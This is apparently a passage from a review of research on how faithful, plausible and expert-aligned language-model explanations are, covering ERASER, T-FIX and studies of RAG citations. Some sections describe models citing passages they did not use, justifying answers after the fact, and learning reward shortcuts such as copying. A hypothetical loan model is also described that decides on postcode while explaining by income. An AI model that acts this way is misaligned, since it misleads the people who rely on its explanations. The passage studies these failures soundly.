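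The difficulty of the question mattered more than any characteristic of the average participant. On easy questions, trust was 4.98 for correct answers and 3.69 for wrong ones. On hard questions, participants trusted wrong answers slightly more than correct ones. This is worrying for people who use an AI model because they can't answer a question themselves. However, Fan and colleagues studied members of the public, and doctors or lawyers working in their own field might do better.

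Herrewijnen and colleagues cite all three studies as evidence that people find self-explanations persuasive even when the model is wrong. Strictly speaking, none of the studies tested self-explanations, because the researchers chose the answers and had the models argue for them. Fan and colleagues also removed the explanations that seemed least trustworthy. A model's explanation of its own mistake may be less persuasive, for instance because it expresses doubt, or more persuasive, since models tend to make mistakes that they rate as plausible. To find out, researchers would have to collect models' own errors, show people the accompanying explanations, and include correct answers for comparison.

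## Comparisons with human and expert reasoning

Readers' ratings show whether people like an explanation. Researchers can also have people do the task themselves, ask for their reasons, and measure how closely the model's reasons match theirs. This tests alignment, and the result depends heavily on whose reasons are collected and how researchers compare them with the model's.

### Overlap with human rationales

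The older method compares the words that people and models mark. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), the benchmark that introduced the sufficiency and comprehensiveness measures, combines seven datasets in which people marked the text that supports the correct answer. One of its scores divides the number of words that both the person and the model marked by the number that either marked. Suppose a person marks eight words of a film review and the model marks six, including five of the person's eight. The overlap is 5/9, or 0.56, and ERASER counts anything above 0.5 as a match. It also calculates an F1 score, 0.71 in this example, which combines the share of the model's words that the person marked (5/6) with the share of the person's words that the model found (5/8).

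DeYoung and colleagues warn that such agreement doesn't establish that the model relied on the marked words, and one of their experiments supports this warning. For each dataset, they used several methods to rank the words in a single model's inputs by importance. One used attention, the weights with which a model combines information from different words. Another used LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour on altered inputs. Attention matched people's rationales better than LIME did on five of the seven datasets, but LIME had the higher comprehensiveness on all seven. On film reviews, LIME agreed with people only slightly better than a random ranking did (0.28 against 0.26, with attention at 0.42), yet its comprehensiveness was three times that of the random ranking.

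Developers can also train a model's explanations to overlap with human rationales. On a dataset of sentence pairs, a select-predict model trained only on the correct labels had an F1 score of 0.26 for overlap with them. When it was also trained on the rationales, that score rose to 0.69, while its classification score rose only from 0.90 to 0.92. So a high overlap may mean only that the model has learned what people highlight.

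A low overlap can still be a useful warning. If the explanation of the loan model's decision highlights the postcode where underwriters highlight income, someone should find out why. The overlap score doesn't show whether the model used the postcode or the explanation method highlighted it by mistake.

In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) asked four open models to list the words behind their answers and compared these with the words people chose. On English film reviews, agreement was mostly moderate, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.4 and 0.6. Agreement depended strongly on text length and task difficulty. For the film reviews, they requested rationales only when the model's answer was correct, so those results don't cover explanations of mistakes.

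They also collected new rationales for claims about climate change, but the three annotators agreed only weakly (0.36). One claim, that the polar bear population has been growing, gave no period or region, and one of its evidence snippets mentioned bears but not polar bears. When people agree this little, a model's low score against any one of them is hard to interpret.

### Disagreement among annotators and experts

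Some of this disagreement comes from careless work or vague instructions. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, paid online workers to mark the important words in film reviews and common-sense questions. Among workers whose previous clients had approved more than 80% of their work, about 17% of the annotations for the common-sense questions had no marked words, although workers were warned that such work would be rejected. Among workers with approval rates above 95%, only 1.7% of these annotations had no marked words.

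The wording of the task affected what even good workers marked. They marked the fewest words when Chiang and Lee asked for words whose removal would make them less confident of the answer, and they marked longer stretches after seeing examples with whole phrases highlighted. Some explanation methods scored better against rationales collected under one set of instructions than under another, so the choice of a "best" method can depend on how the annotators were instructed.

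Most rationale datasets give annotators the correct label and ask them to support it, as *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) points out. An annotator who disagrees with the label then has to argue for an answer they don't believe. That study let annotators choose their own label first.

Even when annotators agree on a label, their reasons may differ. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) makes this point about judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, and measures agreement on labels and on explanations separately. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) gives an example in which an annotator judged a statement against a text and then against an image, and found a contradiction both times, for different but valid reasons. In the text, the girl was playing rather than learning a new program, and in the image, her parents weren't there.

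Experts also disagree about which text supports a prediction. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, gave two specialists in human rights law the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each article of the Convention that an applicant had invoked, the specialists predicted whether the court would find a violation and highlighted the text that supported their prediction. Across the 76 combinations of case and article, the average kappa between the two sets of highlights was 0.24, and only 13 combinations showed moderate agreement (above 0.4).

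Better instructions might remove some of the disagreement between the lawyers, who reported that they needed to know which allegation was the main one and, when an article had several parts, which part was at issue. But Xu and colleagues also note that the Convention is deliberately abstract, so more than one line of argument can justify the same ruling. Comparing single words can also overstate disagreement, because two lawyers who rely on the same fact but highlight different sentences reporting it will count as disagreeing. The court-prediction models that Xu and colleagues tested had low agreement with both experts, but the experts differed so much that no model could have agreed closely with both.

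### How T-FIX scores an explanation

Comparing an explanation with a list of considerations instead of highlighted words avoids the problem of different sentences reporting the same fact. For some benchmarks, experts write such a list for every case. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations. Writing these criteria is expensive, and they apply only to those conversations.

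In *T-FIX*, experts write one list per task, which can then be used for any explanation of that task. Havaldar, You and colleagues released the benchmark in November 2025 and revised it in March 2026. It extends *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) to written explanations. The earlier paper scored groups of input features, such as regions of an image, and found that popular explanation methods matched expert knowledge poorly.

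To produce the criteria, an OpenAI research tool first searched the literature and drafted a list. Experts then removed, added and revised items. Ten experts took part: five in medicine, three in cosmology and two in psychology. One criterion for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is that patients over 65 are more likely to deteriorate quickly. An AI judge, GPT-5-mini, then scores each explanation as follows:

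1. It splits the explanation into separate claims and merges repetitions, so that restating a point earns nothing extra.
2. It filters out claims that the input doesn't support or that don't help explain the prediction.
3. For each criterion, it groups the remaining claims that relate to it.
4. It labels each group's match with the criterion as complete (1), partial (0.5) or none (0).
5. Each claim receives the highest score of any group it belongs to. Claims that the filter removed, or that fit no criterion, receive 0.
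6. The final score is the average over all the claims, including the removed ones.

Suppose a model predicts that an invented patient is at high risk of sepsis and gives five reasons.

| Claim | Judgement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Her temperature is 38.9 °C." | With the heart rate, fully meets a criterion that requires two signs of inflammation | 1 |
| "Her heart rate is 118." | Same group as the temperature | 1 |
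| "Her lactate is raised." | Fits the lactate criterion but gives no value | 0.5 |
| "She looks distressed." | Not in her record | 0 |
| "She is 37." | The age criterion concerns patients over 65 | 0 |

The score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.5. The temperature and heart rate show why the judge groups claims, since neither would meet the inflammation criterion alone.

The average measures how much of the explanation fits the criteria, but it doesn't account for how many criteria the explanation covers. If the model had left out the last two claims, its score would have risen to 0.83 without any new reasoning. The criteria for cardiac arrest include being male and being over 65, so an explanation that said only "The patient is a man, and he is 70" would probably score 1 despite ignoring two minutes of heart recordings. Havaldar and colleagues reply that a good explanation usually needs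 only three to five criteria, so they measure coverage across a whole dataset instead. That is reasonable for ordinary explanations, but short, safe ones can still score well.

### What the models scored

T-FIX covers seven tasks with 100 examples each. In cosmology, models estimate properties of the universe from maps of matter and classify objects such as supernovae by their changing brightness. In psychology, they rate the politeness of messages and name the emotion in Reddit comments. In medicine, they mark where it is safe to cut in gallbladder surgery, and predict cardiac arrest and sepsis. The table shows the scores when the prompt asked only for an answer and an explanation.

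| Task | GPT-5.2-Pro | GPT-5-mini | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matter maps | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Supernovae | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Politeness | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Emotion | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Gallbladder surgery | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
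| Cardiac arrest | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Sepsis | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

Scores vary much more between tasks than between models. GPT-5.2-Pro scored 0.91 on emotion and 0.43 on sepsis, and no model did well on sepsis. This gap may partly reflect differences between the lists of criteria, so it is not clear evidence that the models reason like psychologists but not like doctors. The emotion list has 18 criteria, and one is whether the tone is pleasant or unpleasant, which almost any remark about a comment will fit. The sepsis list has nine, most of them with numerical thresholds.

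The sepsis criteria also describe only warning signs, while half of the patients in the test were not at high risk. A sensible explanation for those patients would cite normal readings, but the judge is instructed to give no credit to claims that contradict a criterion. The paper's examples show the same problem in surgery. The claim that dense adhesions hid the cystic plate, an anatomical landmark, received a low score because the criterion is that the plate should be visible. A surgeon would surely accept this as a reason not to cut, and another criterion on the same list is to change approach when scarring hides the anatomy. The example seems to predate the current scoring scale, so the judge may now treat such claims differently, but the instruction about contradictions remains.

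Havaldar and colleagues also compared four ways of prompting the models. The table shows each method's average results across all models and tasks, and how often it scored highest among the 42 combinations of model and task.

| Prompt | Average score | Times highest |
|---|---|---|
| Give the answer and explain it | 0.71 | 22 |
| Think step by step | 0.70 | 15 |
| Question your own reasoning (Socratic) | 0.63 | 3 |
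| Break the task into subquestions | 0.65 | 2 |

The more elaborate prompts did worse, but this may have more to do with how they made the models write than with how the models reasoned. All four prompts asked for three to five sentences. The Socratic prompt also asked for a "question-and-answer journey", and a sentence such as "I first asked myself what the overall tone was" uses some of that space without giving a reason. For five of the seven tasks, the required format put the answer before the explanation, so the "step-by-step" text was a self-explanation that couldn't have influenced the answer, whatever hidden reasoning the model did first. The comparison fairly tests which prompt produces the most expert-sounding explanation, but it is weak evidence about whether structured reasoning helps.

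Across the benchmark, most correlations between alignment and accuracy were weak or statistically insignificant. On the supernova task, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.63 for alignment but classified only 3.6% of the objects correctly, compared with about 7% expected from random guessing among the 14 classes. Havaldar and colleagues calculate that they would have had a better than 95% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.35 or more, so a strong link is unlikely on these tasks.

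The score describes what a model wrote, not how it reached its answer, so they are wrong to infer from the missing correlation that high-performing models don't rely on expert reasoning. The models were also too inaccurate for a good test. On sepsis, most were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With so many answers close to guesses, even a model that consistently used the expert criteria might show little connection between its explanations and its accuracy.

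### Whether expert alignment is a separate property

T-FIX presents expert alignment as a "missing dimension" that measures of faithfulness and plausibility leave out. This could mean that the concepts differ, as the loan letters show they do, or that their scores vary independently. The paper can't show how the scores are related, because it separates the concepts by definition and never measures faithfulness or plausibility. It compares expert alignment scores only with accuracy.

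The scoring method makes full independence unlikely. On average, the filter removes about 23% of the claims, and each of them counts as 0, so the score also measures grounding in the input, which is close to source faithfulness. An explanation that contained only reasons an expert would give, half of them invented for this patient, would score 0.5, and so would an accurate explanation in which half the claims were irrelevant. Reporting the share of grounded claims separately from their average score would distinguish these cases. In the sepsis example, four of the five claims were grounded, and those averaged 0.63.

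The filter's other condition, that a claim must help explain the prediction, is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness. The judge is given only the input, the output and the claim, with no information about how the model worked, so it can only assess whether the claim would be a sensible reason.

### The judge and the experts

Because an AI judge does all the scoring, the results also depend on how well it applies the criteria. To check this, two annotators each reviewed the same 35 explanations, five per task. They rated the judge's alignment labels as 92% accurate, with half marks for borderline cases, but agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.41). Both were doctoral students in machine learning who had co-written the paper, not experts in the seven fields. They were also reviewing labels the judge had already assigned, and people tend to accept a reasonable-looking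 label that they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

The experts looked at 10 to 20 examples per task and largely agreed with the judge. Their objections were mostly about interpretation. For instance, the judge gave full credit to the claim that a decline in brightness at all wavelengths supported a Type Ia supernova. The astronomers would have given it half credit, because many short-lived events fade that way.

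Havaldar and colleagues also replaced the judge on three tasks and concluded that the pipeline is robust, but their figures support this only weakly. On gallbladder surgery, GPT-5.2-Pro came last of the six models with the usual judge (0.54), second with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (0.68) and first with Qwen2.5-VL-7B (0.69). On matter maps, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.74 with one judge and 0.45 with another. Small differences between models therefore mean little, and scores are comparable only when the judge is the same. *Xpertbench* (2026) tries to anchor its AI judge by showing it a response to each task that experts have already scored with reasons. This makes the scores easier to trust but requires expert work on every task, which T-FIX was designed to avoid.

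T-FIX handles disagreement among experts by letting users replace the criteria. A hospital that distrusts one of the sepsis scores could delete that item and run the benchmark again. This is better than forcing everyone to accept one standard, but nobody has yet shown how much the results would change with a second panel's list. The experts consulted a shared draft written by a language model and left about 90% of it unchanged, so a language model wrote much of the standard used to judge other language models. The draft may have been good, or having a ready-made list may have discouraged the experts from starting with their own priorities.

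There are also no scores for explanations written by experts. Without them, it is unclear how bad 0.43 on sepsis is. A doctor's own notes might score 0.9, or 0.5 because doctors mention things the list leaves out. Having a few doctors explain the same 100 cases would answer this and show how much their scores vary.

### Expert reasons that the model did not use

Even with a better judge and a larger panel, the score would not reveal when an explanation gives expert reasons the model didn't use. If the bank's lending policy were the criteria, the false letter about low income would score 1 and the honest letter about the postcode would score 0.

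This matters most if developers use the score as a target. Havaldar and colleagues suggest that future work could train models to write explanations with strong expert alignment. Such training might lead a model to decide by the experts' criteria, but it would equally reward a model that kept relying on the postcode but learned to write about income. Developers would need a perturbation test to tell the two apart.

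## Experiments on grounding explanations in retrieved sources

Retrieval grounding gives a model source documents to base its explanations on. A bank, for example, can supply its lending policy instead of hoping that the model's reasons match it. The system first splits the documents into short chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system then turns the question into a vector, finds the chunks with the closest vectors, and adds them to the prompt with an instruction to answer from them and cite them.

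Grounding explanations in retrieved sources should make them more faithful to those sources, because the model can take its claims from the documents. The explanations may also be more intelligible, because a refused applicant can look up the cited paragraph and compare the minimum income with their own. They should align better with the bank's criteria too, because the reasons come from its policy. But an explanation could still be unfaithful to the model, which could refuse the applicant because of their postcode and then cite the paragraph on income.

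Some early work also claimed faithfulness. In *XplainLLM*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected explanations of how two models had answered common-sense questions. For a new question, their system retrieves similar examples from the collection and shows them to another model, such as GPT-4, which then explains its own answer. They describe the results as faithfully grounded, but their faithfulness score came from GPT-4-turbo, which compared the explained model with an imagined "perfect" one. Such a judge has access only to text, not to the computation behind an answer. The retrieved explanations also describe other models' choices, so even accurate ones may be false of the model being explained.

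### An answer the model already had

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, by Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, illustrates the problem with a question about the capital of Germany. Most language models can answer "Berlin" without any documents. Suppose a model receives a passage containing the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", answers "Berlin" and cites the passage. The citation is correct, but the output would look the same whether the passage influenced the answer or the model answered from memory.

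Changing the fact in the passage is a better test of whether the model used the passage than removing the passage altogether, as the table shows. If the model still answers Berlin after the passage is removed, it didn't need the passage, but it may have used the passage when it was available and relied on memory only after the removal.

| Passage in the prompt | If the model relies on the passage | If the model relies on memory |
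|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Germany is Berlin" | "Berlin", citing the passage | "Berlin", citing the passage |
| None | "Berlin", from memory | "Berlin", from memory |
| "The capital of Germany is Hamburg" | "Hamburg", citing the passage | "Berlin", citing the passage |

Only the last row distinguishes the two models.

### Citations that follow planted words

Wallat and colleagues tested how a model chooses which passage to cite. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. After the model had answered a question, they took a short phrase that carried a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different passage and asked again. A phrase without context is no reason to cite a passage, so they took citations of the altered passage as signs of post-rationalisation, their term for choosing the answer first and finding a source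 for it afterwards.

The researchers altered passages to attract a citation. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was chosen at random, in 57% when the model had considered it relevant but had not cited it, and in 55% when the model had cited it for something else. The 57% therefore does not measure how often ordinary citations are unfaithful.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, by Khan and Bhuyan, repeats the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of this answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

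They also added a control that measures how often the model would cite the passage without the planted words. This rate is zero for a passage the model had not cited, because removing the words restores the original prompt. It is 100% for a passage the model had already cited for another sentence, so counting citations to that passage would not show whether the planted words had any effect.

When the words were planted in uncited passages, the model cited those passages for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia text, and for 2.9% on a set about other web text. The two studies used different models, prompts and ways of counting, so it is unclear why these rates are lower than the earlier 57%.

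Neither study shows where the answers came from. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the right passage both times and only cited the wrong one. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that the altered passage contains words from the claim, so citing it could be an overly literal response to the instruction to use the passages. The safest conclusion is that a few matching words are sometimes enough to determine which passage a model cites.

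*How Do LLMs Cite?*, by van Dort and Heuss, found a possible mechanism for citation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other to find which ones made the model start a citation. An important signal was whether the name in the question also appeared in the document. The activations at the answer itself mattered less than expected if the model cited a document because it had found the answer there. Amplifying the components they had identified restored over 90% of the citations the model had wrongly left out and hardly changed its answers.

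This suggests that the model's citations and answers come from partly separate processes. But the irrelevant documents were random facts with the same sentence structure, so the model could usually identify the relevant ones by matching names. It might do more than match names when several documents mention the same name.

### Changing the facts in a passage

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran the test from the last row of the Berlin table. They gave a model a question and five passages, then picked a number, usually a year, that appeared in both its answer and the passages. They replaced that number in the passages with a false one and asked again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had answered from memory. Qwen2.5-7B followed an edited passage and reported that the first iPhone came out in 1967. But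 it dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1977, citing three passages, although the edited text gave 1952.

| Model | Answers from memory (%) | 95% interval | Share of these with a citation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2 | 0.6 to 2.6 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5 | 4.5 to 9.3 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3 | 6.1 to 11.2 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2 | 6.0 to 11.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3 | 10.4 to 16.9 | 89 |
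| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7 | 12.6 to 19.4 | 94 |

The four larger models cited sources for their answers from memory about as often as for their other answers, so a citation didn't help readers tell which answers came from memory. Still, all six models followed the passages in at least 84% of the cases that gave a clear result. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original numbers without any passages, but it followed the edited text for 191 of them, so a model doesn't necessarily use an answer it already has.

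Larger Qwen models answered from memory more often. The largest one tested had only 14 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether the trend continues in today's leading models. Researchers could run the test on commercial models too, since it only requires asking a question again with edited passages.

The rates also depend on how far the false year is from the true one. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when the false year was two to five years off and in 16.3% when it was more than a century off. Ignoring an absurd date is arguably good behaviour, and Abbas and colleagues accept that they partly measured resistance to implausible evidence. In a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false number but added the one from memory and a warning that the source looked wrong. This may be the most useful response, because the reader learns about the conflict.

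Small oversights can also distort the results. The researchers at first edited the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the true year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

Most automatic citation checkers test whether the cited passage supports the claim. Abbas and colleagues found that a standard checker did no better than chance at telling whether an answer came from memory or from the passages. They argue that this is unavoidable, because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That is a good argument about ordinary passages, where the support is real. But in this experiment the original number had been edited out of every passage, so the passages did not support the answers from memory, and an accurate checker should have detected this. The result may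 therefore reflect the checker's poor handling of numbers more than the limits of checking support.

Abbas and colleagues also looked for ways to detect answers from memory without editing anything. Methods that delete one passage at a time did only a little better than chance, as the Berlin example would suggest. The best methods, which compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages, had an average AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. However, they mainly detected whether the model had memorized the number, not whether it had used that memory.

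### Adherence to programming textbooks

Explanations usually contain more than one fact. Sovrano and Bacchelli tested longer explanations using 90 popular questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, such as "What is dependency injection?" They used 30 questions for each of three open textbooks, which covered Java, Python and the less common language Pharo. Six models answered every question with and without retrieval. With retrieval, the models received up to ten chunks of the textbook and were told to combine the most relevant ones and cite a page for every statement.

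The researchers measured source faithfulness as the share of clauses in an explanation that adhered to the textbook. A clause counted as adherent if the similarity between its vector and that of a textbook clause was above 0.7.

Without retrieval, the median score was 0%, although the models answered the questions correctly. Their explanations evidently used different terms from the textbook or covered different points. With retrieval, the medians ranged from 22% to 40%.

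| Model | Ordinary retrieval (median, %) | With implicit questions (median, %) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 40.0 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.3 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 33.3 | 46.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 29.3 | No clear gain |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 35.4 |
| GPT-4o | 22.2 | No clear gain |

Even with the textbook in the prompt and an instruction to use it, more than half of a typical explanation had no close match in the book. When asked how to read a file with a particular encoding in Pharo, GPT-4o recommended a component called UTF8TextConverter, which the Pharo textbook never mentions. The advice may be right, but a student could not trace it to the book.

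The second column of results comes from a method that Sovrano and Bacchelli call chain-of-illocution prompting. It is based on the philosopher Peter Achinstein's view that explaining means answering both the question asked and the unspoken questions a listener would need answered to understand. Ordinary retrieval searches only for the question asked, which leaves the model to supply the background from memory. The researchers therefore had a language model write almost 64,000 questions, covering every paragraph of the textbooks. For each user question, the system picks five of these and retrieves text for them too. For a question about dependency injection, the five included "What is the Dependency Inversion Principle?"

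Adherence rose by an average of 34% in relative terms. The largest relative gain, 64% for Llama 3 8B, was a rise of 21 percentage points. Part of the gain may come from the larger amount of retrieved text rather than from the questions, because the method retrieves up to ten chunks for each of six questions instead of ten in total. However, the researchers report that changing the number of chunks made little difference in their ordinary set-up.

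The comparison with no retrieval also provides some causal evidence. The median was zero without the textbook, so the retrieved text probably influenced most of the adherent clauses. But the score can't be used to tell which statements came from the book or whether the cited pages support them. Similarity doesn't establish support, since a clause and its negation can have similar vectors.

Closer adherence to retrieved text can cause errors when retrieval fails. The Pharo textbook rarely mentions the operator "yourself", and the system failed to retrieve those passages. The smaller models then produced the false claim that the operator doesn't exist, while the larger ones usually avoided this error by using knowledge from their training.

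### Ratings without the citations

Sovrano and Bacchelli then tested whether readers would like the more adherent explanations less. They recruited 220 people with programming experience and kept 165, after excluding those who had rushed or had given every explanation full marks. For each of six questions, each participant rated three explanations, one from each method, on a scale from 0 to 10. Ninety participants rated GPT-3.5-turbo's explanations and 75 rated GPT-4o's.

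| Outcome | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of clauses that match the textbook | Source faithfulness, and alignment if the textbook is the accepted standard | Higher with retrieval, and for most models higher again with implicit questions |
| Perceived correctness | Plausibility | No significant fall with implicit questions |
| Relevance | Readers' opinion of how well the explanation addresses the question | No significant fall with implicit questions |
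| Satisfaction | Readers' willingness to recommend the explanation | No significant fall with implicit questions |

Neither retrieval method scored significantly higher than no retrieval. For popular questions that the models could already answer, readers apparently noticed no benefit from the textbook. Ratings didn't fall significantly either, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't prove that they were equal.

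The researchers removed the page references before showing participants the explanations. They also showed an accepted Stack Overflow answer next to each explanation, which gave participants an easier way to judge correctness. The study therefore could not test whether citations help people check an answer, which is the main benefit citations are supposed to give readers. It also did not test whether participants understood dependency injection better afterwards.

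These explanations describe programming rather than the model's own decisions, so the question of whether they are faithful to the model hardly arises. Only the page references could imply something about how the model produced its answer, and the study didn't test them.

### Rewarding the use of evidence

Developers now train some models to search for themselves, using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training does not directly reward accurate citations. Khan and Bhuyan compared three such agents with the Qwen model they were trained from. Two of the agents cited planted passages about as often as the original model. The third, R-Search, did so slightly more often, and the difference was significant only on the web text (5.9% against 2.9%). The study would probably have detected a change of seven percentage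 points, so a large improvement is unlikely, at least when agents receive fixed passages instead of searching for their own.

Some developers reward citations directly. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a judge model scores each claim 1 if the cited sources fully support it, 0.5 if they partly do, and 0 if they don't. *VeriCite* (2025) applies a similar check after the model drafts its answer and discards the statements that fail. Both methods aim at source faithfulness, so a loan model that relied on the postcode but accurately cited the income rule would pass either check.

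Models can also learn shortcuts to earning such rewards. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that rewarding supported sentences encourages models to copy sentences from the passages, and that penalizing copying only led them to other shortcuts. Judging each sentence by its own credit rather than by the whole answer's score worked better, but two AI judges rated the resulting answers only about as good as the model's answers before training.

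Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, reward the reasoning trace instead. Their agent writes a piece of trace after each search, and a judge model decides whether it makes proper use of the retrieved text. Across seven question sets, the average score for using the text rose from 0.608 to 0.697, and the share of correct answers rose from 0.431 to 0.447. The score for using the text rose from 0.762 to 0.933 on one set but only from 0.349 to 0.354 on another.

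The same judge supplied the training rewards and scored the trained agent, so part of the gain may reflect that judge's scoring tendencies. Its judgments had matched one researcher's on 91 of 100 examples, but that was before an agent had been trained on its rewards. When Xu, Wu and colleagues applied the reward from the start of training, the score rose further, to 0.766, but accuracy was only 0.433.

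They call the measure a kind of faithfulness. It tests whether the trace is consistent with the retrieved text, but an agent could summarise a passage correctly and still answer from memory. Editing the passages, as Abbas and colleagues did, would show whether the training had changed that.

### Citing the model's own knowledge

Another approach is to let the model rely on memory as long as it discloses this. *CiteEval* (2025), a method for evaluating citations, includes a special marker for facts from the model's own knowledge. In its example, a sentence compares two network devices, a hub and a switch. The retrieved source supports the half about the hub, and the half about the switch comes from the model. If the sentence ends with one ordinary citation, readers may assume the source supports both halves.

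Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, trained models to cite retrieved documents and their own internal knowledge separately. In one example, the model must name the capital of the country where governments signed the Treaty on European Union. It quotes a retrieved document that places the signing in Maastricht, in the Netherlands, then adds from its own knowledge that the capital is Amsterdam, with a stated confidence of 0.8.

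The training helped most when the documents lacked the answer but the model knew it. In that situation, Llama-3.1-70B answered 57.3% of questions correctly with only instructions and two examples, and 75.6% after training. The share of its sentences supported by their references rose from 51.6% to 75.7%. This share again measures support, although here the reference can be a statement the model wrote itself.

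The models labelled their references themselves, and some labels were false. Shen and colleagues looked at questions that the models could not answer from memory but whose answers were in the documents. Some references that the models labelled as their own knowledge contained the answer, presumably taken from the documents. After training, this happened in 5.4% of the references that the 8B model labelled this way and 10.5% of those from the 70B model, compared with 14.3% and 11.1% when the models had only instructions and examples. The researchers did not penalise this in training because they thought a well-rewritten document could still help users.

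### Which properties retrieval improves

Retrieval has improved source faithfulness. The clearest evidence is the rise in textbook adherence from a median of zero. When the source is also the accepted authority, as a textbook is for a student, the same result is evidence of better alignment. It is weaker evidence of alignment for decisions such as loans, because an explanation can quote the lending policy accurately but cite a rule that an underwriter would not have applied to the case.

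The evidence on faithfulness to the model is mixed. The models that Abbas and colleagues tested usually followed the passages, so many citations probably point to text that influenced the answer. But none of these experiments compared explanations with and without retrieval, so they don't establish that retrieval improves faithfulness. They also don't establish that it makes explanations more intelligible, which would require giving readers the citations and then testing what they had learned.

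A bank could check its own letters by lowering the minimum income in the retrieved copy of its policy and resubmitting the applications that the model had refused under that rule. If the model still refused applicants who now met the minimum, and still cited that paragraph of the policy, the rule was at most part of the reason.

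## Experiments on structured reasoning

Structured reasoning changes the steps a model takes between reading and answering, whereas retrieval changes what it reads. If the answer results from those steps, they should be a faithful explanation of it. Researchers have tried to ensure this in three ways, and the table shows which link each one guarantees.

| Design | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
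| The model writes steps, then an answer | The steps exist before the answer, so they can influence it | That the answer follows from the steps |
| The model translates the problem into a formal language, and a separate program (a solver) computes the answer | The answer follows from the formal text | That the translation is right, or why the model chose it |
| The model writes one reasoning sequence, then derives the answer and the explanation from it separately | Neither output can influence the other | That either output relies on the sequence |

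If the bank's model writes steps and then answers, it still has the whole application when it decides, so the postcode can affect the decision directly.

### Handing the calculation to a solver

Lyu (2024), in *Faithful and Useful Explanations by Large Language Models*, describes a method from 2023 called Faithful Chain-of-Thought, which closes this gap for part of the process. A language model writes a short program with comments in plain language, and an ordinary interpreter runs it. In one problem, Claire makes a three-egg omelette every morning, and the question is how many dozen eggs she eats in four weeks. A shortened version of the program looks like this:

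| Comment | Code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eggs in a dozen | `dozen = 12` | 12 |
| Eggs in a week | `week = 3 * 7` | 21 |
| Eggs in four weeks | `total = week * 4` | 84 |
| Dozens in four weeks | `answer = total / dozen` | 7 |

With ordinary step-by-step prompting, the model got as far as 84 eggs and gave 84 as its answer.

The interpreter gets the answer by running the code, so the code is certain to show how the answer was produced, even when the answer is wrong. In another problem, Martin would lose 1.25 pounds a week on one breakfast and gain 1.75 on another, and the question is how far apart his weights would be after five weeks. The correct answer is 6.25 + 8.75 = 15 pounds. The model's program subtracted instead of adding, which gives 2.5. A reader can find the mistake in the program's last line, which is an advantage over a trace that might have nothing to do with the answer. But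 the program doesn't show why the model subtracted.

*Logic-LM* (2023), which describes a similar system for logic problems, claims faithful reasoning only if the model has formulated the problem correctly. A correct answer requires a correct formulation, but Martin's program shows that an account of the calculation can be faithful without one.

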